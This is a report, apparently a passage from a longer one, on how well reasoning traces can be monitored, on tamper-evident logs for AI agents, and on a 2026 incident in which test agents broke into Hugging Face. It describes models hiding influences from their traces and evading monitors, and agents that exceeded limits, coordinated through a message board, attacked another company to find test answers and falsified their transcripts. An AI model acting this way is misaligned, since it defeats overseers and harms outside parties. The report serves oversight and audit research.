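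Sex and the clinical detail must have influenced the diagnoses mostly while the model was writing its reasoning, although the written reasoning did not show this influence. The model almost never got these diagnoses right without a trace, so it could not simply have chosen its answer beforehand. To test whether it worked through the laboratory values in writing and adjusted for sex at the end, the researchers inserted the missing fact only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the clinical detail.

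Bürger and colleagues conclude that "necessary" is too coarse a category. Monitoring may still be reliable if the misconduct itself, such as planning a complicated deception, requires many consecutive steps of written thought, which they expect it does. A bias, by contrast, can influence many small steps without any of them being about the bias.

The experiments covered only harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The method also gives a rate for a group of answers, so it cannot show whether sex influenced a particular patient's diagnosis. A model that listed every fact as important would get a perfect score without being informative.

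Sex is a legitimate consideration in diagnosing thyroid disease, but usually not in deciding who gets a loan. A bank that searched its model's reasoning traces for signs of discrimination might find none even if the model was discriminating. Removing the applicant's sex and comparing the decisions would be a better test.

### How well models can control their traces

A model that could deliberately control what it writes in its trace could hide misconduct whenever it detected a monitor, which would be a worse problem than unintended omissions. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, a March 2026 study by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues in collaboration with OpenAI, measured this ability. The tests gave models ordinary problems along with an instruction about the trace, such as solving a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome" there. Claude Sonnet 4.5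 followed instructions of this kind 5% of the time. Models followed such instructions much better in their final answers.

OpenAI announced the result under the title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, and began tracking this ability in its own models with GPT-5.4.

Van Deventer and colleagues found the result less reassuring. The models they tested nearly always begin their reasoning with one of a few stock phrases, such as "Okay", and many of the test instructions apply from the first word. After the opening, the models followed several kinds of instruction far more often. Leaving out an awkward fact halfway through would not require an unusual opening, so low scores may understate how much control models have over their reasoning.

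The link between control and monitorability also depends on the type of control. Across twelve models, those better at adding text or changing its style often had traces that were easier to monitor, while those better at leaving things out had less monitorable traces in some tests. The pattern is rough because the sample is small, but it suggests that a single score for control combines abilities that are related to monitorability in different ways.

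*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) points to a more direct danger in a version of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b whose reasoning traces had become controllable. Even when it wasn't told to hide anything, this version was harder to monitor than the original. It completed side tasks without mentioning them in its reasoning. Its traces were also shorter, but that explained only part of the difference. The experiment used one specially prepared model, so others may behave differently.

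### GPT-6 Astra

Six months after the reassuring announcement, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but also harder to monitor. "Better aligned" here means that the model kept more closely to what its users and developers intended.

The change in control was large. Among traces of roughly 1,000 tokens, these shares followed the instruction:

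| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one test, models were told to think about anything except the question. The two older models wrote about the instruction and then about the answer. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and still answered correctly. OpenAI does not think the description contained a hidden code. Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, so it may not have needed to encode any in the description.

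Astra also volunteered less than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its traces were shorter, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of the same length, but not in every test. In a set of health questions where a patient's opinion influenced the answer, Astra's trace gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. In some programming tasks with a forbidden shortcut, GPT-5.6 Sol's traces more openly described the shortcut as a way around the rule, while Astra's often presented it as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but it makes the shortcut harder to detect with a monitor that relies on wording.

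Monitors given only the models' actions were more successful with Astra than with its predecessor. In the health questions, for example, Astra acknowledged the patient's opinion more often in its final answers, even though it did so less often in its traces.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade oversight, the model sometimes did so without being detected. Monitors given both its actions and its written reasoning caught far more of this evasion than monitors given only the reasoning.

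OpenAI has not found the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the traces to any significant degree, and it has largely ruled out changes to the model's architecture. Control increased during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, as did the ability to work without written reasoning. If the two are connected, avoiding penalties on the trace may not be enough to keep future traces informative.

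The claim that Astra is better aligned also depends partly on monitoring. OpenAI re-ran 54,218 of its employees' past programming tasks and had a monitor classify each model's response. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received. Some of this improvement could be false, because a model whose misconduct is harder to detect would also receive fewer flags. Such errors probably account for little of the difference, since serious flags concern acts such as deleting data without permission, which a monitor can detect without reading the model's reasoning. The comparison is much less informative about subtle misconduct.

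The possibility of a test also appeared in Astra's traces in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where this happened with either model, the reduction in serious flags was about 57%. This is somewhat reassuring, but the exclusion removes only the cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion.

OpenAI now wants auditing methods that don't rely only on a model's written reasoning. It is studying monitors that read a model's internal values and models that report their own misconduct. It also promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new evidence of good behaviour, but it has not stated the limit.

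Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so outside auditors can run it, keep its raw traces and inspect its internal values. Customers of a closed model usually cannot do this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces the first open-weight model from the AI developer Reflection.

### What an auditor can conclude

An incriminating trace is stronger evidence than a clean one. Suppose the clinic's assistant sends 10,000 emails, 100 of them improper. The trace reveals the breach in 30 of the 100, and it looks incriminating for 10 of the 9,900 proper emails. These figures are invented, but they show the imbalance:

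| The auditor knows | Chance that the email was improper |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the trace | 1% |
| The trace looks incriminating | 30 / 40 = 75% |
| The trace looks clean | 70 / 9,960 = 0.7% |

A clean trace hardly changes the estimated chance that an email is improper, because most improper emails have clean traces too. If the assistant became better at leaving breaches out of its traces and revealed only 5 of the 100, a clean trace would reduce that chance from 1% to 0.95%.

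Auditors need to check even an incriminating trace against what the model did. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's traces in the programming tests looked suspicious because the model had tried a forbidden shortcut and then undone it. A person who considers lying and decides against it has not lied, and an audit that punished such traces would repeat the mistake of penalising a model for what it writes.

Good intentions in a trace are also weak evidence of good behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises with limits on what it could attack. In a group of runs chosen because they were likely to go wrong, Astra considered those limits in every trace but often went beyond them. An auditor who counted how often an assistant mentioned the consent form would therefore learn little about whether it obeyed the form.

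Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about oversight should state which property they tested, which version of the trace they used and which links in the argument they assumed. For the clinic, a statement that a regulator could check might read: "The monitor found 80% of planted violations when it read raw traces and emails. We have not tested it on summaries, and we do not claim that the traces explain the assistant's decisions."

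An auditor should ask the vendor for raw traces where possible and label summaries as summaries. The log should include the commands, attachments and delivery receipts alongside the trace, and it should be protected against later changes. Investigators will depend on the same material to reconstruct a system's motives after an incident. A trace is likely to omit some influences, such as a patient's sex or a sender's impressive job title. To test for one of these, the auditor can change that one detail, run the request again and compare what the assistant does.

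## Tamper-evident logs for AI agents

A tamper-evident log lets a reviewer detect whether someone has changed an entry since the software wrote it. If the clinic's assistant sends a patient's full file to her employer, someone at the clinic may later be tempted to edit the entry to list only a certificate. Two designs use established cryptographic methods to make such edits detectable. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a log of a language model's whole history, from its training data to its daily use. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log of each action an agent takes.

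### What the two designs record

Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to be able to find out which version of a model was running when something went wrong, and who had approved it. Their open-source software library writes an entry when:

- a developer registers a dataset, or a training run starts, finishes or saves a model
- a web server passes a request to the model and returns the answer
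- a member of staff approves a deployment, waives a control or vouches for something, such as a licence

Small add-ons to the training and server software write the technical entries automatically. Staff use a command-line tool to record their decisions, along with a name, a reason and any conditions. For each request, the log holds fingerprints of the request and the answer, the response time and, if the operator wants it, a short preview.

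In one of the paper's invented cases, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that does not suit the customer's income. The log would show which model and settings were active and who had authorised them. The bank would still have to examine other records and interview staff to learn why the chatbot gave that advice.

The Flight Recorder intercepts each tool call, such as a command to the email program, and writes an entry with eight fields. For the clinic, they would hold the following:

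| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Intent | The email the model proposed, with its address and attachment |
| Policy evaluation | The filter's verdict and the version of the policy |
| Human approval | Who approved the email, when, and what the screen showed them |
| Execution | The exact command that the email program received |
| Effects | The delivery receipt or an error message |
| Context provenance | Fingerprints of what the assistant had read, such as the consent form |
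| Code provenance | The versions of the assistant and its tools |
| Delegation provenance | Any other agent that asked for the email, and the authority it passed on |

An entry includes the action's effects, so the recorder can complete it only after the email program has responded. But Goukassian's "No Log = No Action" rule requires a sealed entry before the action.

Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude the model's reasoning from the log. They argue that reasoning traces vary between models and versions and may expose private information or trade secrets, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging them. A reviewer could therefore see that the assistant read the consent form before it sent the file, but not how it interpreted the form.

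### How a hash chain works

Both designs use SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns any text into a 64-character fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

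h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the entry and H is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues' library uses the fixed value "GENESIS" in place of a fingerprint. A short chain might look like this, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters:

| Entry | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed after someone edits entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Certificate sent to employer | 7c41 | 7c41 |
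| 2. Full file sent to employer | b90e | 51a3 |
| 3. Reminder sent to patient | 2fd8 | e60c |

Suppose an employee changes "full file" to "certificate" in entry 2. When a reviewer recomputes the chain, the fingerprint for entry 2 is 51a3, but the log still lists b90e. If the employee replaces b90e with 51a3, entry 2 looks correct, but the fingerprint for entry 3 is now e60c instead of 2fd8. The employee can replace that fingerprint too. The chain is then consistent, so a reviewer who has only the log will find nothing wrong.

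Someone who controlled the logger could rebuild a long chain almost as easily as a short one. The Flight Recorder takes about 48 microseconds to write an entry, so at that speed rebuilding a million entries would take under a minute.

Deleting entries from the end is even easier. As *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a shortened log looks like a log of fewer events. An auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, as Ojewale and colleagues write, but only if the auditor knows from another source how the chain should end.

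### Keeping a fingerprint outside

The remedy is to give the latest fingerprint to someone the operator does not control. If the clinic's auditor had received 2fd8 on the day of the email, the auditor would notice that the employee's rebuilt chain ends in e60c instead. The auditor can do this without seeing the log, and the fingerprint reveals almost nothing about its entries.

If the software mixes a secret key into each fingerprint, an intruder who can edit the log but lacks the key cannot rebuild the chain. However, the operator, in this case the clinic, usually has the key, so this does not protect the patient if the clinic itself alters the log.

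The Flight Recorder publishes its fingerprints on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It groups entries into batches, computes a fingerprint for each batch and combines it with the previous batch's published fingerprint. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch's published fingerprint no longer matches the remaining log.

Entries remain vulnerable until the recorder publishes their batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of publishing 100,000 entries from an agent that takes one action per second:

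| Entries per batch | Time before publication | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | up to 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | up to 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | up to 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

They measured the amount of computing on a test network and assumed the prices, so the dollar figures are only a guide.

Most organisations would not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for an internal audit, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when both sides already trust it. They recommend public blockchains for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party. The clinic could send its regulator a fingerprint every evening, but an employee could still change that day's entries before it was sent.

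According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a published fingerprint shows that a record existed in a particular form by a certain time and that any later change would be detectable. It doesn't show that the record is true. If an employee enters a false record before the software publishes the fingerprint, the log protects the false record from undetected changes.

### One entry among a million

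To check an entry in a hash chain, an auditor needs that entry and every later one up to a fingerprint that someone else holds. Providing them all is impractical for a long log and would expose other patients' records. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining the fingerprints in pairs until only one, called the root, remains.

Take four entries with the fingerprints a, b, c and d:

p = H(a, b), q = H(c, d), root = H(p, q)

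To prove that the third entry is in the log, the clinic gives the auditor that entry and the fingerprints d and p. The auditor computes c from the entry, then q from c and d, then the root from p and q, and compares it with the root the clinic published earlier. The clinic cannot substitute a different entry, because it would have to find fingerprints that lead to the same root.

Four entries require two fingerprints, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Twenty fingerprints are enough for a log of a million entries, since 2^20 = 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. The Flight Recorder's batches of 100 entries need only seven, plus the published fingerprint of the previous batch.

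The proof shows only that an entry is in the log. The log could still contain other entries about the same patient, and the software may not have recorded everything the assistant did.

### What the tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues timed the Flight Recorder on synthetic workloads of up to 10,000 tool calls. The full version took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. The paper's abstract presents the full version's totals as the overhead, but the actual increase is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. About one entry in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch, which the software then had to prepare for publication.

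Either delay is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a language model to respond. In a smaller test that replayed 38 actions from real programming agents, the recorder added about 14 microseconds to each action.

The researchers then tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. These are the numbers of changes that each version detected:

| Change | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With published fingerprints |
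|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping two entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Showing someone a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. The tests produced no false alarms. These results confirm that the software works as designed, but they provide little evidence that it would catch a determined forger. Someone with full control of the machine could also rebuild the Merkle trees, and only a copy or a fingerprint held elsewhere would reveal the forgery.

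In another test, the researchers planted failures in synthetic logs and searched for the causes. A text search for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the Flight Recorder's fields returned only the relevant one. This would save an investigator a lot of time, but the benefit comes from the structured fields, not the cryptography. The researchers also wrote the queries themselves and compared their design with a very basic log.

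Ojewale and colleagues describe their library's overhead as modest but publish no measurements. They show that a developer can connect the library to common training software with a few lines of code, and they leave the study of how auditors would use the records to future work.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

Calling a log "tamper-proof" can give the impression that it is a reliable account of what happened. Three separate properties are involved:

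| Property | Question | What can secure it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Has anyone changed the log since? | A hash chain with a fingerprint held outside |
| Completeness | Did the log leave anything out? | A second record from an independent source that the agent cannot avoid |
| Truth | Was the stated reason the real one? | Nothing in cryptography |

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a simple proof that integrity does not imply completeness. Suppose an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval, and logs both. In a second case, it also sends a third email without approval and does not log it. The agent's log is identical in both cases, so no check of the log alone can tell them apart. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the third email was never logged.

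Zhao also reports an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026), who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the record that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that record flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The hash chain could detect only changes made after the software wrote the entries, and nobody had made any.

An auditor can check an agent's log against independent records. In a hypothetical teaching case by Zhao, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditor compares the agent's log with the mail gateway's delivery records and the approvals issued by a separate authorisation server. One email has a logged click on "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no approval for it. The missing approval breaks the firm's policy, so this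 one email disproves the claim.

To confirm the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery with an approval. One email was sent during an hour for which the server's log is lost, so Zhao treats the result as undecidable instead of assuming a violation. Elsewhere, the gateway recorded four emails, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have bypassed its log, the software may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

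Cryptography can help show that a log is complete if someone other than the agent operates the recorder. *HANSARD* (2026) places independent recorders wherever an agent calls a model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to its memory or delegates a task. Each recorder numbers its entries and publishes fingerprints of them, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. The guarantee covers only the channels the recorders monitor. If the clinic's assistant could upload files through an unmonitored web form, those uploads would leave no gap in the numbering.

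Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their design does not aim for completeness. They suggest that special hardware could later prove that an unmodified program handled every tool call, though they expect some ways around it to remain.

Tamper-evident logs cannot establish whether a stated reason is true. Suppose the assistant logs "The consent form covers the full file" as its reason for sending the file. The chain proves that the log contained this sentence when the clinic published the fingerprint. The sentence may still be wrong about the form, and it may not have influenced the decision, since a reasoning trace does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Similarly, a signed approval shows that someone used an employee's account to approve the email, but not that the employee had opened the attachment.

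Some questions also require facts that a log of actions would not normally include. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) gives the example of whether a human could have intervened. This can be answered only if the log records who had the authority to stop the action and how much time they had.

### What guidelines ask operators to log

In May 2026, AI developers, government institutes and academics met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. The consensus they published, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends that developers of agents log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning traces. The traces should cover how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. The consensus also recommends that operators protect the log against tampering.

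This is much more than the Flight Recorder stores. A record of rejected plans could be very useful to the clinic. If it showed that the assistant had considered sending only the certificate and decided against it, the clinic would know that the assistant had not overlooked that option. But the log can hold only what the model wrote about its plans. The Flight Recorder's list of documents the assistant had read is more reliable, although it does not show which ones affected its decision.

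The financial sector's open-source foundation FINOS takes a graded approach in FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*:

| Tier | Suitable for | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low-stakes work under human review, where leaks are a bigger risk than missing records | Only basic security events, plus a written justification |
| 1 | Moderate stakes and testing | Inputs, tool calls and outcomes, in enough detail to reproduce a fault |
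| 2 | Decisions that affect customers or need an explanation | Also the reasoning, which the agent writes before each tool call |
| 3 | High-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems | Also the full context, with tamper-evident storage |

Matching the log to the risk makes sense, but it is less clear why tamper-evident storage appears only in the top tier. Bindschaedler and colleagues' results suggest that it takes microseconds, whereas the written reasoning in tier 2 requires the model to generate extra text for every action. An operator at tier 1 could add a hash chain with very little overhead and would have better evidence in a dispute.

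FINOS also recommends that outsiders be able to verify a log without special access to the provider's systems. A log that only the operator can verify may meet a legal duty to keep records but still be weak evidence against the operator.

### Hidden reasoning and runs that nobody can repeat

FINOS concludes that organisations cannot fully reach tier 3 if their model provider hides the reasoning trace, and that they should document this limitation. They can ask the model to write a reason before each tool call, as tier 2 requires, but that reason may differ from the hidden trace.

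Ojewale and colleagues propose a method for confidential logs that could help here. An organisation publishes a signed reference to a record, with a fingerprint of its contents, and keeps the record private. A model provider could do this for each hidden trace and release the trace only to an authorised investigator, who could check that it was unchanged. This would require the provider's cooperation, and the clinic would still not see the reasoning.

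Investigators may also want to rerun the assistant on the same input, but the output may differ. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes that this happens even with settings that should remove all randomness. *AgentReplay* (2026) attributes it to small numerical differences, which arise when the provider changes the hardware, processes a different number of requests together or adds numbers in a different order. If two words are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks.

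Differences between repeated runs may be small. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which a second run reproduced more than 98% of tokens with fixed settings, and all of them on fixed hardware. But a clinic that uses a provider's shared service cannot choose the hardware, and a single different word early in a trace could lead to a different action.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) recommends recording each output of the model, feeding these recordings into the rest of the software during a replay, and reporting how often the model repeats its original action. For most audits, the recorded output matters more than a replay because the auditor wants to know what the agent actually did. A replay is useful for testing what the agent would have done if, for example, the request had not mentioned a deadline.

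Some developers store only fingerprints of prompts and answers, as the hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) does by default. This protects privacy and lets people check whether a saved copy is genuine, but nobody can recover a lost prompt or answer from its fingerprint.

### Agents from several companies

If the clinic's assistant asks a pharmacy's agent to arrange a prescription, and that agent contacts an insurer, each company has its own log and its own stake in what the logs show. The Singapore guidance makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping such logs consistent. That works when one company coordinates all the agents, but the clinic, the pharmacy and the insurer may have no common coordinator.

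The Flight Recorder links the logs directly. When the pharmacy's agent acts on the clinic's request, its log entry includes the fingerprint of the clinic's entry and the limits of the authority it received. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that the clinic should sign the grant of authority, so the pharmacy cannot later claim broader permission than it had.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service an agent contacts should record the agent's requests. If a clinic's AI assistant sent a request to a pharmacy, the pharmacy's computer would sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the clinic could read it, and publish it in a public log that nobody could alter without detection. The clinic could then reconstruct what its assistant did even if the company hosting the assistant had falsified its own log.

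In tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it over a network. At this speed, an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about half a minute. Each receipt took up 467 bytes.

An agent that contacts no participating service leaves no receipts, and a dishonest service can sign a false one. The operator of the public log could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests publishing receipts in several logs, or having the owner download a whole log and search it. The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera states that none did in 2026.

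### Storage and the right to be forgotten

The fingerprints take up little space. At 512 bytes per entry, a million actions would need about half a gigabyte. But emails, attachments and reasoning traces can be much larger, and someone has to read them. Ojewale and colleagues expect logs with millions of records to need software that summarises them and picks out unusual events. They also advise recording metadata instead of full text where possible.

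Personal data is harder to handle because a patient may have the right to get her data erased, but deleting an entry breaks a hash chain. The usual solution is to store the encrypted text outside the chain and put only its hash in the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that deletes the encrypted text after a set period, keeps the entry, and adds another recording the deletion. The chain remains valid, and a reviewer can still see that the system made a decision and what the outcome was. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026) uses a similar method.

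Operators can also destroy the key and leave the encrypted text in place, which is useful when backup copies exist. This is harder with the Flight Recorder, which derives each entry's key from a batch key and each batch key from a master secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that deleting an entry's key is not enough, because the software can derive it again from the batch key. By the same reasoning, deleting the batch key is not enough either, because anyone with the master secret can derive it again. Destroying the master secret would make every patient's records unreadable. A separate random key for each patient would avoid this, but the clinic would have to store and protect many more keys.

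The entry that remains after erasure may still reveal information. If a record consisted only of a diagnosis, anyone with a list of diagnoses could compute the fingerprint of each and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to the text before computing the fingerprint prevents this, provided the clinic destroys that value along with the text. The time of the email and the employer's address might still identify the patient. Neither Bindschaedler and colleagues nor the FSTP paper claims that these methods satisfy data protection law.

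## How logs were used to investigate the 2026 Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's software recorded the agents' actions and reasoning traces throughout, and in many of the traces the agents described the attack openly. But OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after it ended.

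The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. To pass a task, an agent has to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with its usual cybersecurity filters off so that it could measure what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but many discovered that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. They used it as a message board to plan the attack on Hugging Face.

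OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both appeared on 26 August. The second is by two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### Why the link took until 20 July

OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

| Date | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
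|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training left each other messages and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent doing this |
| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and a message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic brought down the package server | Staff found signs of a takeover, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
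| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alert, and staff began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face |

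The two companies made the link by comparing records. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the break-in. Its investigators had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible through this exchange.

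The alert that started this inquiry was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had not attacked those systems, the link might have taken even longer to find.

The logs contained enough evidence to detect the break-in sooner. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of reasoning traces on its employees' use of coding agents rather than on research tests. The tools that raised alarms during the attack checked for signals such as unusual network traffic and logins. They could detect unusual activity, but not that an agent had written about breaking into another company.

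People also failed to pass on or act on what they found. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance in early July. But responders had identified a message board on 27 June, and another team had seen one in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on.

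After Hugging Face's disclosure, a search of recent transcripts for the company's name would probably have found the attack. This is easier to see in hindsight, because agents often have harmless reasons to mention a site that hosts datasets. OpenAI's inquiry of 17 July treated the company as a possible victim, and OpenAI's report does not describe a search of its own agents' records at that point.

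This account of the delay comes from OpenAI alone. Its agreement with METR excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its own investigation.

### How METR checked that it had the right records

METR and Redwood's investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked with a copy of the main message board and transcripts of individual agents, including their raw reasoning traces. The board held about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split to send. After sorting the entries by text pattern, the investigators counted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

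At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR tested how complete this set was by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

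For the third visit, OpenAI selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. This brought the total to about 1,300. A new sample of 100 messages gave a much better result:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

METR concluded that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity, but that these transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of the actions, because many had gaps or ended early. With a sample of 100, either figure could be off by several percentage points.

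Comparing the transcripts with the board is a good check for completeness because the two were separate records. The transcripts alone would not have shown that most of the relevant ones were missing. The fuller set also changed the findings, since the investigators discovered only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

Another problem was that the transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. Winfield's draft standard for a robot's black box requires a time on every record. Here, METR had to estimate the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for instance in the output of a command. If an agent saw time t₁ at step n₁ and time t₂ at step n₂, the estimate for a step n between them is

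t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) · (n − n₁) / (n₂ − n₁)

An agent that read 10:00 on a clock at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160 would therefore have reached step 120 at about 10:10. In about 139,000 tests on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. However, the worst estimate was about nine hours off, and most of the tests came from stretches where clock readings were close together.

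### Reading transcripts with the help of a suspect

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so people could read only a small part of them. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and spent roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The work went like this:

1. The model read every section of every transcript, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. It listed relevant entries and rated each from 1 to 5.
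2. An AI agent read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, followed them up in the transcripts and wrote a report.
3. The investigators read selected passages and checked the agent's claims where they could.

They ran twelve such searches on the full set. The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

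GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a title that suggested routine diagnostics. The AI analyst did not clearly describe this as deceptive. The investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. The AI jury that graded security analyses for Li and colleagues was similarly lenient.

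METR found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed one. METR could have reduced this risk by having an unrelated model repeat some of the searches. Without AI, though, a review of this size would have been impossible in the time available.

### Who took part, and when

The reports agree closely on the main times, which are in UTC:

| Event | METR | OpenAI |
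|---|---|---|
| An agent found working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
| Agents first obtained data from inside a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| Agents first ran a command on one | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

The agreement is reassuring, but it is not fully independent confirmation because METR took some technical details from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines. METR also mentions two working credentials, whereas OpenAI counts 14.

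The count of about 1,200 agents on the message board is fairly reliable because it comes mainly from a text search. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, but that number depends on what qualifies as taking part, which GPT-5.6 Sol judged from the transcripts. METR's definition included preparatory work, such as looking for exposed credentials, so a narrower definition would give a lower number.

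About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's report, which is mainly about the damage, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's staff reconstructed about 17,600 attack actions from the company's own logs. The logs could show what happened to its machines, but they did not contain the agents' reasoning traces.

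### What the agents wanted

According to Fortune (2026), the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account concluded from the logs that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do. OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

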